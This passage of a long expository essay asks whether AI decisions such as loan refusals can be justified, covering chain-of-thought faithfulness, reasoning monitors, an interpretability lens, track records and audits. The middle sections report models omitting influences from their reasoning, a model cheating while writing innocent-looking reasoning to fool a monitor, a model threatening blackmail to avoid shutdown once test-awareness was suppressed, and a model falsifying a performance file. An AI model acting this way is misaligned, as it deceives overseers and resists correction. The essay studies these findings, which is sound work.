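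DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, compared with 39% in Anthropic's and 59% in another that Barez and colleagues cite. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement. When Young changed the method of judging, the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The new method first searched the reasoning for words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of language models. The search counted any mention, even when the text presented the answer as the result of independent reasoning, whereas the original judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

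Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so a model that was unsure between two options could have changed its answer by chance, leaving no influence to disclose. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but different researchers keep finding omissions. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran over 9,000 test cases with planted hints and describes the result as "systematic underreporting".

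People who see only the final answer learn less. Searching by keyword alone, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one of OpenAI's models, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation for at least some of the gap is that the prompt told them to select one option, and a reply of little more than a letter can't give reasons. Still, if the bank sends applicants only the model's final text, they could miss an influence that the reasoning acknowledged.

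### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with a false one. Any short account of a large calculation has to leave things out, so a text that omits the hint may still describe part of what produced the answer.

They ran the hint test on three small models, and it labelled at least 80% of the reasoning unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. If the reasoning had not affected the answer, the answer should have stayed the same. In many settings it changed more than 20% of the time, and in one, 60%. The reasoning had affected those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

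Zaman and Srivastava also generated many reasoning texts for the same question. With the professor hint, one model mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 attempts about 90% of the time, while the other two models stayed below 50%. With hints in tags or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the 90% result as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness.

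The refused applicant gets only one explanation, though. If each text has a 13% chance of mentioning the note in his file, at least one of 16 texts will mention it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but the single text he receives will omit it 87% of the time. The note might also influence the decision through a text that doesn't mention it. For example, the note could lead the model to write that missed payments are very serious, and that sentence could lead it to recommend a refusal. The sentence would be part of the cause, but the applicant would dispute the missed payments when he should be disputing the note.

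Omissions matter less when the reader can check the reasoning. If a model works out the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12, anyone can confirm that the third side is √169 = 13 and that the total is 30. The steps then justify the answer even if the network got it another way. Barez and colleagues describe a similar view about medicine, in which a model copies a diagnosis from similar past cases but explains it with textbook knowledge that a doctor can check. They warn that such explanations can hide biases in how the model really works. The bank's model can't prove that the man will default, so whether its stated reasons justify the decision depends more on whether they are its real ones.

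### Monitoring asks less of the text than justification does

Barez and colleagues want people to stop treating written reasoning as a sufficient explanation of a model. They examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 presented them as a way to interpret models. They consider written reasoning faithful only if it is correct, its steps affect the answer, and it discloses every relevant factor that affected the answer. To check whether a step affects the answer, they suggest removing or rewording it and seeing whether the answer changes.

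Korbak and colleagues accept that a model's written reasoning is incomplete but recommend using it for monitoring. An automated monitor would read the reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour, so that people could block an action or look at it more closely. This has already worked in research, where models that exploited flaws in their training tasks often wrote phrases such as "Let's hack". Yoshua Bengio signed both papers, which are compatible because a monitor can be useful even if it misses some misbehaviour.

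Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 tasks. Its reasoning gives it away in 60 of them, and the monitor also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other 9,900 tasks:

| | Tasks | Misbehaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 159 | 60 | 38% |
| Not flagged | 9,841 | 40 | 0.4% |

If people review every flagged task, they can stop 60% of the misbehaviour by looking at fewer than 2% of the tasks. That would be a valuable safeguard, but it does very little to justify the model's decision on any single task. Most flagged tasks were fine, and 40 bad ones were not flagged. An applicant who is refused without his case being flagged learns almost nothing about whether the model had good reasons to refuse him.

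Monitoring should work best for dangerous tasks that are hard enough to require written reasoning, such as planning sabotage without getting caught. Korbak and colleagues don't claim that every harmful act requires it. A model might also write only the innocent part of its reasoning, so they warn against treating harmless-looking text as strong evidence of safety.

They also call the opportunity fragile. Training that rewards only correct answers does not directly encourage readable reasoning, so the text could drift away from ordinary English. Developers could make the problem worse by rewarding reasoning that looks good. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers made a monitor's verdict part of the reward, and the model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat. New kinds of network might do long calculations internally, without writing any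 text.

This creates a conflict between monitoring a model and explaining its decisions to the public. Korbak and colleagues note that if developers show the model's reasoning to users, they may come under pressure to train it to look safe, which could make it less useful to monitors. A bank that sent the reasoning to refused applicants would be tempted to do the same, because it would want text that nobody could use against it.

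*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using an ordinary language model to track two properties of a model's written reasoning: legibility, or how easily a reader can follow it, and coverage, or how much of the reasoning behind the answer is written out. Outsiders can't yet track monitorability well. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, an audit of what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose, found that none of them provides all four of the indicators it recommends. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that developers also need other ways to audit models.

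### Reading activations instead of text

One alternative is to study a model's internal activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually look for a measurement that reveals something about a particular network, whereas SHAP applies one formula to every model. But Bordt and colleagues think these researchers, like those who develop post-hoc explanations, still need to say which concrete question their measurement answers.

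*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), introduces a method called the Jacobian lens, which has a fairly clear answer. At each layer, a network represents each token as a long list of numbers. Write h(ℓ, t) for the list at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) for the list at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The lens uses the average

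J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)]

The derivative measures how a tiny change in the first list affects the second. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying the current activations by J(ℓ) estimates their typical effect on the last layer, and the model's final step then turns the result into a score for every token. The highest scores give a short list of words that the activations tend to make the model write, now or later, across many contexts.

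The listed words could still be a by-product that plays no part in the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports tests of this in which researchers changed the model's activations. When a model completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" likewise changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. This is good evidence that the model used those patterns to reach its answers.

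The lens can miss information that a model uses. In another test, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The information that the passage was in Spanish must also have reached the output by a route that the lens didn't capture.

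The routes that the lens misses matter for simple decisions. When the researchers removed the strongest patterns that the lens finds, the model almost lost its ability to reason in several steps, but it still answered multiple-choice questions and classified texts as positive or negative about as well as before. Sorting loan applications might be closer to these simpler tasks. If so, a postcode could influence the recommendation without any related word appearing in the lens.

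Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the method is approximate and incomplete. It produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network's layers, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

### What the lens adds to a safety test

The lens has changed how researchers interpret at least one safety test. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the role of an email assistant that discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Some earlier Claude models had threatened to blackmail him, but Sonnet 4.5 never did, which looked like good evidence that it was safer. However, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers switched off the patterns associated with being tested and ran the scenario again, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

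Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on signs that the scenario was staged. The original result was therefore weaker evidence about how the model would behave without those signs. Switching off patterns might also disrupt a model in other ways, so researchers need to check that switching off unrelated patterns of similar strength doesn't have the same effect. The researchers used the words in the lens to choose what to change, but the main evidence came from how the model behaved afterwards. Anthropic does not link the finding to any decision about releasing the model.

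In another example, from checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that recorded it. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. A reviewer could have caught this from the edit alone, though the word is some evidence that it wasn't an accident. The lens was more informative for a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code. On ordinary coding requests, it showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of that model's response, even when the code looked unremarkable. It showed nothing similar for an unmodified model.

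An auditor would still have to interpret these words. "Fake" appeared in the blackmail scenario, where it seemed to refer to the test, and in the sabotage model, where it seemed to refer to the model's own work. It also appeared when a model read search results that someone had written to manipulate it. An auditor who saw only the word couldn't tell these cases apart. In the sabotage example, the researchers knew about the fault before they looked. To rely on the lens with an unfamiliar model, an auditor would need to know how often it shows suspicious words in sound models and how often it shows none in faulty ones.

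Korbak and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in support of the hope that many risks from advanced AI would be much easier to address if people could interpret the systems. The group, which includes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, also doubted in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability was ready. They wrote that reliable, practical tools for overseeing AI agents would "require further research breakthroughs". The lens came a year later and made real progress on their concern about practical use, since its output led to an experiment that exposed a weakness in a safety test. Its successes so far are better evidence that it can find some problems than that a model is safe when it finds none.

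A bank that rents a language model over the internet usually can't use the lens, because it can't see the model's activations. Anthropic has released code for applying the method to models that anyone can download, so a bank could examine one of those itself. For a closed model, it would have to rely on the developer or on someone the developer had given access to.

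## Can a track record justify trust without an explanation?

A bank or hospital that can't tell how a model reaches its decisions can still count how often the model has been right. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies heavily on evidence of this kind. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies people's moods. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023), Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard disagree with London but accept that there are many such cases, including electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression.

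London thinks demanding explanations can also do harm. Medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment that makes sense may still fail. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London also worries that hospitals may choose a simpler model even though it misses more tumours. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that patients gain something in return.

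In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) interprets London as arguing that medical AI should be evaluated by the same standards as other treatments, preferably in randomised trials. Regulators would then approve a model only for the task it had been shown to perform well, just as they approve a drug for a specific condition. They could approve a model that accurately predicts who will die of pneumonia under normal care for making that prediction, but not for deciding to send asthma patients home.

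### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed a theory of justified belief called computational reliabilism for computer simulations, which take far too many steps for anyone to follow. They borrowed a comparison from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A bad espresso machine may make one good cup by luck, but if a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too. In the same way, a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation usually gives true results.

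Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match observations
- robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways agree
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself

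In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medicine. They imagine a black box called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that staff can justifiably believe a dose is right because the system is reliable. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning in general and groups the evidence into three types: the algorithm's technical performance, its use of established science, and how well its results survive debate and testing by other researchers.

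Durán contrasts this with theories that require justification to come from inside the algorithm. A loan officer who holds such a theory wants to see how the model got from the application to a score of 0.55. An officer who agrees with Durán asks how the bank built and tested the model, and how accurate its earlier scores were.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation algorithms only move the problem. SHAP is a second program, and the officer needs a reason to believe that its chart describes the first one. But their own evidence has a similar problem, because someone has to show that the validation methods are reliable. Durán and Formanek accept this and ask researchers to give reasons for trusting each method, but admit they can't say where the chain of reasons ends. The chain is easier to end for forecasts than for explanations, because a bank can compare a forecast with what the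 borrower did but usually has no such outcome to compare with a SHAP value.

The theory covers whether to believe an algorithm's output, but not what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that reliably detects when a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Doctors who believe the algorithm can still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics immediately, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

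Durán doesn't think that high accuracy is enough even for belief. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people, and it had an AUC of 0.954. Durán argues that this result doesn't give anyone a good reason to believe that a particular man is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used no research on either.

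A network's track record with one mix of people can be a poor guide to how often it will be right when it flags someone from another. Suppose the network recognises 95% of criminals and clears 95% of other people. About 40% of the photographs in its record showed people who had convictions or were wanted by the police, so about 93% of those it flagged would be criminals. If the police then used it in a town of 10,000 people, 100 of them criminals, it would flag 95 criminals and 495 innocent people. Only 16% of those flagged would be criminals, even though the network would be just as accurate at recognising criminals and clearing others as before.

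### How much a clean record proves

Suppose dose-AI has calculated 300 doses without a dangerous error. If it made such errors 1% of the time, the chance of 300 good doses in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A clean run would therefore be surprising if the true error rate were 1% or more. Statisticians express this as a 95% upper bound, the rate p at which n clean cases in a row would have only a 5% chance:

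(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Three hundred doses without a dangerous error are compatible with nearly 50 such errors in the next 5,000. If there were one error in the 300 doses, the bound would rise to about 1.6%, and the hospital would need about 470 doses in total, with no second error, to bring it back to 1%.

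The formula assumes that the cases are independent and that future cases will resemble them. If the 300 doses went to only 20 patients, they provide much less evidence than one dose each to 300 patients. If all the patients came from one hospital, the record doesn't show how much the error rate varies between hospitals.

Credit models make enough errors for a bank to measure their error rate. If 550 of 1,000 past applicants who scored 0.55 repaid their loans, the 95% interval for the true repayment rate is about 52% to 58%. If only 50 applicants had that score and the same share repaid, the interval would be about 41% to 69%.

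### A randomised trial in breast screening

The MASAI trial is a recent example of a record that supports using a medical AI system. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, a commercial AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

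*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared how many interval cancers occurred in each group. These are cancers found between a clear screening result and the next screening, so a high rate suggests that screening is missing cancers. The first row below comes from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), and the others from Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

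| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to test whether screening with AI was meaningfully worse than screening without it, and found that it wasn't. The difference in the first row is about 11 cancers, with some 53,000 women in each group, and could easily be chance, so AusDoc's headline claims more than the trial established. The difference in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031). AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports earlier results in which AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased cancer detection by 29% without more false positives. Its headline is wrong about interval cancers, which were less common in the AI group. AJMC, a medical news outlet, quotes Gommers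 as saying that the results "potentially justify" using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

This case for the AI doesn't depend on anyone explaining its risk scores. But the trial tested radiologists working with the AI, whose marks gave them something to check. No group used the AI without the marks, so the trial can't show how much they helped. It also provides no evidence about an AI that reads mammograms alone. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit either, since some might never have harmed the women who had them.

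### When patients, data or the model change

Grote's main objection to London is that the results of model trials transfer less well to new settings than the results of drug trials. If a drug trial includes enough people from all the relevant groups, doctors can often expect similar effects elsewhere. But a model can fail at another hospital in the same city if that hospital uses different cameras or labels its data differently. Grote cites a model that, during development, outperformed expert ophthalmologists at detecting diabetic eye disease. When a hospital in Thailand used the model, it couldn't grade many of the images because of poor lighting.

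Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. His example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. It had been reported as a success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. This disagreement doesn't prove that the system was wrong, and Durán notes that the American claims were inflated. But a hospital in Copenhagen couldn't assume that the system would perform as well there as it had in New York.

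A model with a good track record in one place can also become unreliable there when conditions change. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a toxic factory that causes severe cancers in one postal district. A model learns to diagnose a serious cancer when a scan from that district is unclear, and at first it is right to do so. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may keep diagnosing serious cancers there, and some patients may have unnecessary surgery.

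Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin always works the same way, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. A hospital that installs an updated model is in effect prescribing a new drug. Some of the old evidence may still apply, because the developer used the same methods, but the hospital has to test the new version to find out how much.

### Failures that a record hides

Some failures never enter the record. If a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have caused trouble, the patient recovers and the diagnosis looks correct. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials, not Durán and Jongsma's reliability indicators, can reveal this kind of overtreatment. A bank has a similar problem with applicants it refuses. It could lend to a random sample of them to see who repays, but with the invented figures used earlier, the expected loss on 200 loans to applicants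 with a score of 0.55 would be £30,000.

A track record needs a very large number of cases to show that failures are rare. A hospital that treats 1,000 patients a year would need 30 years without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and by then it would have replaced the model several times. Durán discusses the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave some patients overdoses of radiation. Testing had missed critical bugs, and the machine had no backup safety mechanism to stop them from harming patients.

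An average can hide a group of patients for whom the model works badly. A model that is correct for 97% of 10,000 patients could be correct for 98% of 9,500 of them and only 78% of the other 500. The hospital can find this by reporting results for each group separately, but only if it thinks of the right group and has recorded who belongs to it. Dividing the record also leaves less evidence about each group. If a group has 30 patients and no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 10%, however many other patients the hospital has treated.

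A language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the share of tests in which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Awareness alone doesn't prove that the model's behaviour changed, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in Anthropic's staged scenario only after researchers switched off the patterns associated with being tested.

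This undermines the 3/n calculation, which treats tests as a fair sample of later use. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, 30,000 clean tests may show only how it behaves in tests. More realistic tests can help, as can checking the model's behaviour in real use, but more tests of the same kind can't. A credit model that only adds up weighted points doesn't have this problem, because it can't detect a test.

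### The reply from defenders of interpretability

Hatherley and colleagues argue against London that a preference for accurate black boxes can itself be, in his phrase, a "lethal prejudice." A more accurate model doesn't automatically make patients healthier, because doctors have to interpret its outputs and act on them. Studies have found that people sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, and more often when they find the algorithm opaque. If doctors ignore an excellent black box, their patients might be better off with a slightly less accurate model that the doctors understand and use. Hatherley and colleagues also cite Rudin's argument that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth.

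Accuracy on stored scans isn't enough to justify trust, which is a reason to run trials like MASAI. Its results already reflect how radiologists reacted to the AI, whether or not they understood it. Grote credits London with insisting that success be measured by patients' health. The remaining disagreement is partly about which model to choose before such a trial exists, and a trial could help settle that too. Researchers could give some doctors an accurate black box and others a less accurate interpretable model, then compare their patients' outcomes.

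*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* (*Hastings Center Report*) argues that explanations that only approximate a black box can still make doctors and AI more accurate together and help doctors justify their decisions. Such a gain in accuracy is possible for a particular system, but the pooled experiments on explanations give little reason to expect a large one.

Grote compares three approaches by asking how well each one shows whether a model will work in new settings, and how well it helps doctors and models make decisions together:

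| | Will the model work elsewhere? | When should a doctor overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc explanations | They can expose an obvious shortcut, but usually explain one case at a time | A heat map marks a region without showing what is wrong there |
| Reliability and trials | They test performance directly, but the results may not transfer | They give little guidance about an individual patient |
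| Interpretable models | Developers can check that the model uses medical knowledge | Doctors can compare the model's reasons with their own |

Grote considers computational reliabilism a promising research programme, but too vague to show when a medical model is good enough. Durán and Jongsma say that a reliable system is more likely to be right next time than an unreliable one that was right once by luck. Grote objects that a model could meet this standard just by being slightly better than a very poor one.

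Grote prefers interpretable models, including neural networks with readable parts. His main example is a model that compares suspicious areas on a mammogram with typical cases it learned from images that radiologists had annotated. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote acknowledges that nobody had yet shown that this design reduces doctors' errors, or compared it with an unrestricted network. His preference is partly a value judgement, since he would rather have a model that performs steadily across hospitals than one that does very well in some conditions and fails badly in others. There is much less evidence for the mammography model than for the system in MASAI, but a doctor can see more easily why it flagged a particular area.

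### What insight into a model can add

Looking inside a model can show that its good record won't transfer to new settings. Grote describes a study of models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many relied on text printed on the images, the edges of the picture or the position of the patient's shoulders. A hospital that learns this can expect the model to fail on X-rays with different markings, before collecting any results from its own patients. Testing at other hospitals could also have exposed the fault, but only after someone had gathered the data.

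People can sometimes rule out a rare failure with a proof instead of a long record. Suppose engineers add a few lines to dose-AI that reject any dose above a fixed safe limit. A programmer can read those lines and confirm that no larger dose can get through, provided that the rest of the machine works as intended. The programmer can do this without observing 30,000 patients or understanding how the network calculates a dose. The proof doesn't show that doses below the limit are right for each patient, so the hospital still needs a record for those.

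Insight into how a model works can also suggest which groups to examine separately and whether the model has detected that it is being tested. Durán and Jongsma accept transparency as one source of evidence about reliability. They also call it "necessary, although not sufficient", which Véliz and colleagues find hard to reconcile with Durán and Jongsma's claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency. It is easier to defend the view that transparency is useful but not necessary, because the MASAI trial gave good evidence for using an AI system without explaining how it calculated its scores.

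A method for looking inside models needs a track record too. Researchers could plant known faults in 300 models and count how many the method misses. If it found every one, they could conclude that it probably misses fewer than 1% of such faults, but they would know much less about how well it finds kinds of fault they hadn't thought to plant.

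## Can reputation and outside checks replace explanations?

Few people have the data or training to establish a model's track record themselves. The manager of a small credit union who wants to buy a credit model has to rely on what vendors, consultants and other buyers tell her, and her loan applicants have to rely on what she tells them.

The philosopher John Hardwig called this kind of reliance blind because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disagrees, arguing that a layperson can lack an expert's reasons for a claim and still have reasons to think the expert has good ones.

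### How a layperson can choose between experts

Goldman imagines a novice who has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe, and lists five kinds of evidence she might use. Suppose the manager has offers from two vendors, each claiming its model predicts defaults better.

She can listen to the vendors argue. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't check it and exoteric if she can. Most of what the vendors say about their models will be esoteric to her, and so will a chart of SHAP values. But she may notice that one vendor rebuts every point the other makes, while its own points go unanswered. Goldman accepts this as an indication of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He puts much less weight on quick and smooth replies, since skilled debaters can sound better informed than they are.

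She can also count how many other experts side with each vendor. Goldman shows that this helps only if the experts are at least partly independent. Suppose she thinks a model is equally likely to be good or bad, and reviewer X recommends 80% of good models and 40% of bad ones. His recommendation makes the odds 2:1 that the model is good. If reviewer Y recommends it too, the odds depend on a second factor:

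odds = [P(X recommends | good) / P(X recommends | bad)] × [P(Y recommends | X does, good) / P(Y recommends | X does, bad)]

If Y tests the model himself and is as discerning as X, the second factor is also 2 and the odds become 4:1, or 80%. If Y repeats whatever X writes, the factor is 1 and the odds stay at 2:1, or 67%. Y also adds nothing if he follows X in only 70% of cases, as long as he does so equally often for good and bad models. Sales figures have the same weakness, because a thousand banks may have bought a model mainly because other banks had.

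Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower does sometimes provide evidence. If Y is good at picking reviewers to follow, his choice of X is some evidence about X, but the manager would have to know that Y is good at this.

Goldman's third kind of evidence is what other experts think of the two vendors' competence, including any formal credentials those experts have given them. The fourth is evidence of interests and biases. Goldman cites a finding that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may prefer to sponsor studies of drugs they already expect to do well, so the gap doesn't prove that sponsorship distorted the conclusions. Even so, a reader learns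 little when a company-sponsored study reaches no unfavourable conclusion, because so few do. Goldman thinks a bias that affects a whole field is harder for a novice to detect, because the other experts she might ask will share it.

The fifth kind, past track records, may be the best. Goldman argues that novices can use it because anyone can eventually check some statements that only experts could evaluate when they were made. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see whether it happens. Likewise, the manager can't evaluate a forecast that 4% of a group of borrowers will default, but three years later she can count the defaults.

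Goldman then extends this to experts whose records nobody has checked. If an expert has proved herself, the people she trains probably have similar knowledge, and her opinion of other experts is some evidence of their expertise. Reputation is useful when it rests on such a record. Goldman also recognises a merely "reputational" expert, someone whom people widely believe to be an expert whether or not he is one.

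A new model usually has no record of its own, only its maker's reputation. By analogy with Goldman's trainees, relying on that reputation is reasonable to the extent that the same people built the model with the same methods and checks as the maker's earlier models. But a company can keep its brand name after changing its methods.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* grants that assessing the experts is more promising than assessing the issue directly, but doubts that novices can reliably reach a better justified judgement this way. Goldman himself calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

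### What people say when they have no record to go on

*What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (Inie, 2024) reports a survey of more than 450 people from over 30 countries. Inie showed them pairs of short descriptions of invented products, such as a driverless bus and a driverless truck, and asked which they would trust more and why. From about 3,000 written answers, she identified four lines of reasoning, which she named "human favoritism", "black box", "OPSEC" (short for operations security) and "wicked world, tame computers".

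One participant disliked handing over personal data but expected a system that used it to be more accurate. Inie had described each product both in technical terms and in the style of an excited news story, and which version people saw also affected some of their evaluations.

None of the products came from a maker with a history, so the survey can't show how much weight people give to reputation. It does show that people have reasons for trusting or distrusting a product before anyone could have evidence about it. Inie also cites an experiment with a system that estimates calories, in which being fair about bias raised trust scores more than anything else the researchers tried. But dishonest vendors can also sound fair if they have nothing to lose by it.

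### When a good name keeps a provider honest

Suppose a vendor could win a contract by claiming that its credit model is more accurate than it is, and would make an extra £200,000 (all the figures here are invented). A bank that trusts the vendor brings it £50,000 of profit a year. The vendor values each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's, so all the later business with that bank is worth

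£50,000 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = £450,000

If the bank discovers the lie, it takes its business elsewhere. The vendor does better to be honest when

chance of discovery × value of later business > gain from the lie

| | Later business at stake | Chance of discovery | Expected loss | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single sale | £0 | 60% | £0 | Yes |
| One regular customer | £450,000 | 60% | £270,000 | No |
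| One regular customer, fault hard to detect | £450,000 | 20% | £90,000 | Yes |
| Ten regular customers who talk to each other | £4,500,000 | 20% | £900,000 | No |

The last row shows the case for reputation. If one bank has a bad experience, the vendor loses all ten customers, so even a small chance of discovery is enough to deter it. This also protects a new customer who will buy only once, if the others would hear about that customer's bad experience.

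Delay in discovering a fault weakens the incentive to be honest. If the bank needs five years of defaults to notice the fault, the future business the company would lose is worth only about £266,000 today. With a 60% chance of discovery, the expected loss is £159,000, so lying is profitable again. A company that may not survive the year, or that thinks it has to beat a rival now, gives later business even less weight.

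The bank's customers are in a worse position than the bank. Wrong refusals often stay hidden from both, and the vendor can keep an excellent reputation with the banks that pay it while harming customers whose opinions don't affect its sales.

### Audits and certificates

An audit can raise the chance of discovery. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require developers of the most powerful AI models to undergo independent audits. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York don't require independent audits.

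The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. Every year, an outside auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the framework and the Act's transparency rules. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can forbid copying and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

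The auditor checks whether the developer follows a framework that the developer wrote itself. If the framework sets a high threshold for calling a model dangerous, the developer can pass the audit by applying that threshold faithfully. The audit therefore gives good evidence that the developer follows its framework, but weaker evidence that the framework is strict enough.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The Senate's version forbids either of them to have a financial interest in the other, as well as payment that depends on the result. But an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to avoid offending the developer. Penalties are small for companies of this size. Carahsoft, a government software vendor, puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and up to $3 million for each later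 one.

At the federal level there is only a voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and a committee of the board. The external auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended", according to the accord's text as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). As in Illinois, the company decides what the controls are meant to do.

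Certification gives laypeople the result of a check in a form they can use. A certifier, usually paid by the applicant, checks a product or company against a published standard and issues a certificate if it passes. A manager buying a model then needs to know only whether the vendor has the certificate and whether the certifier is reliable. Certificates can mislead when the standard is lax, when the vendor changes the model after certification, or when certifiers compete for customers by being lenient.

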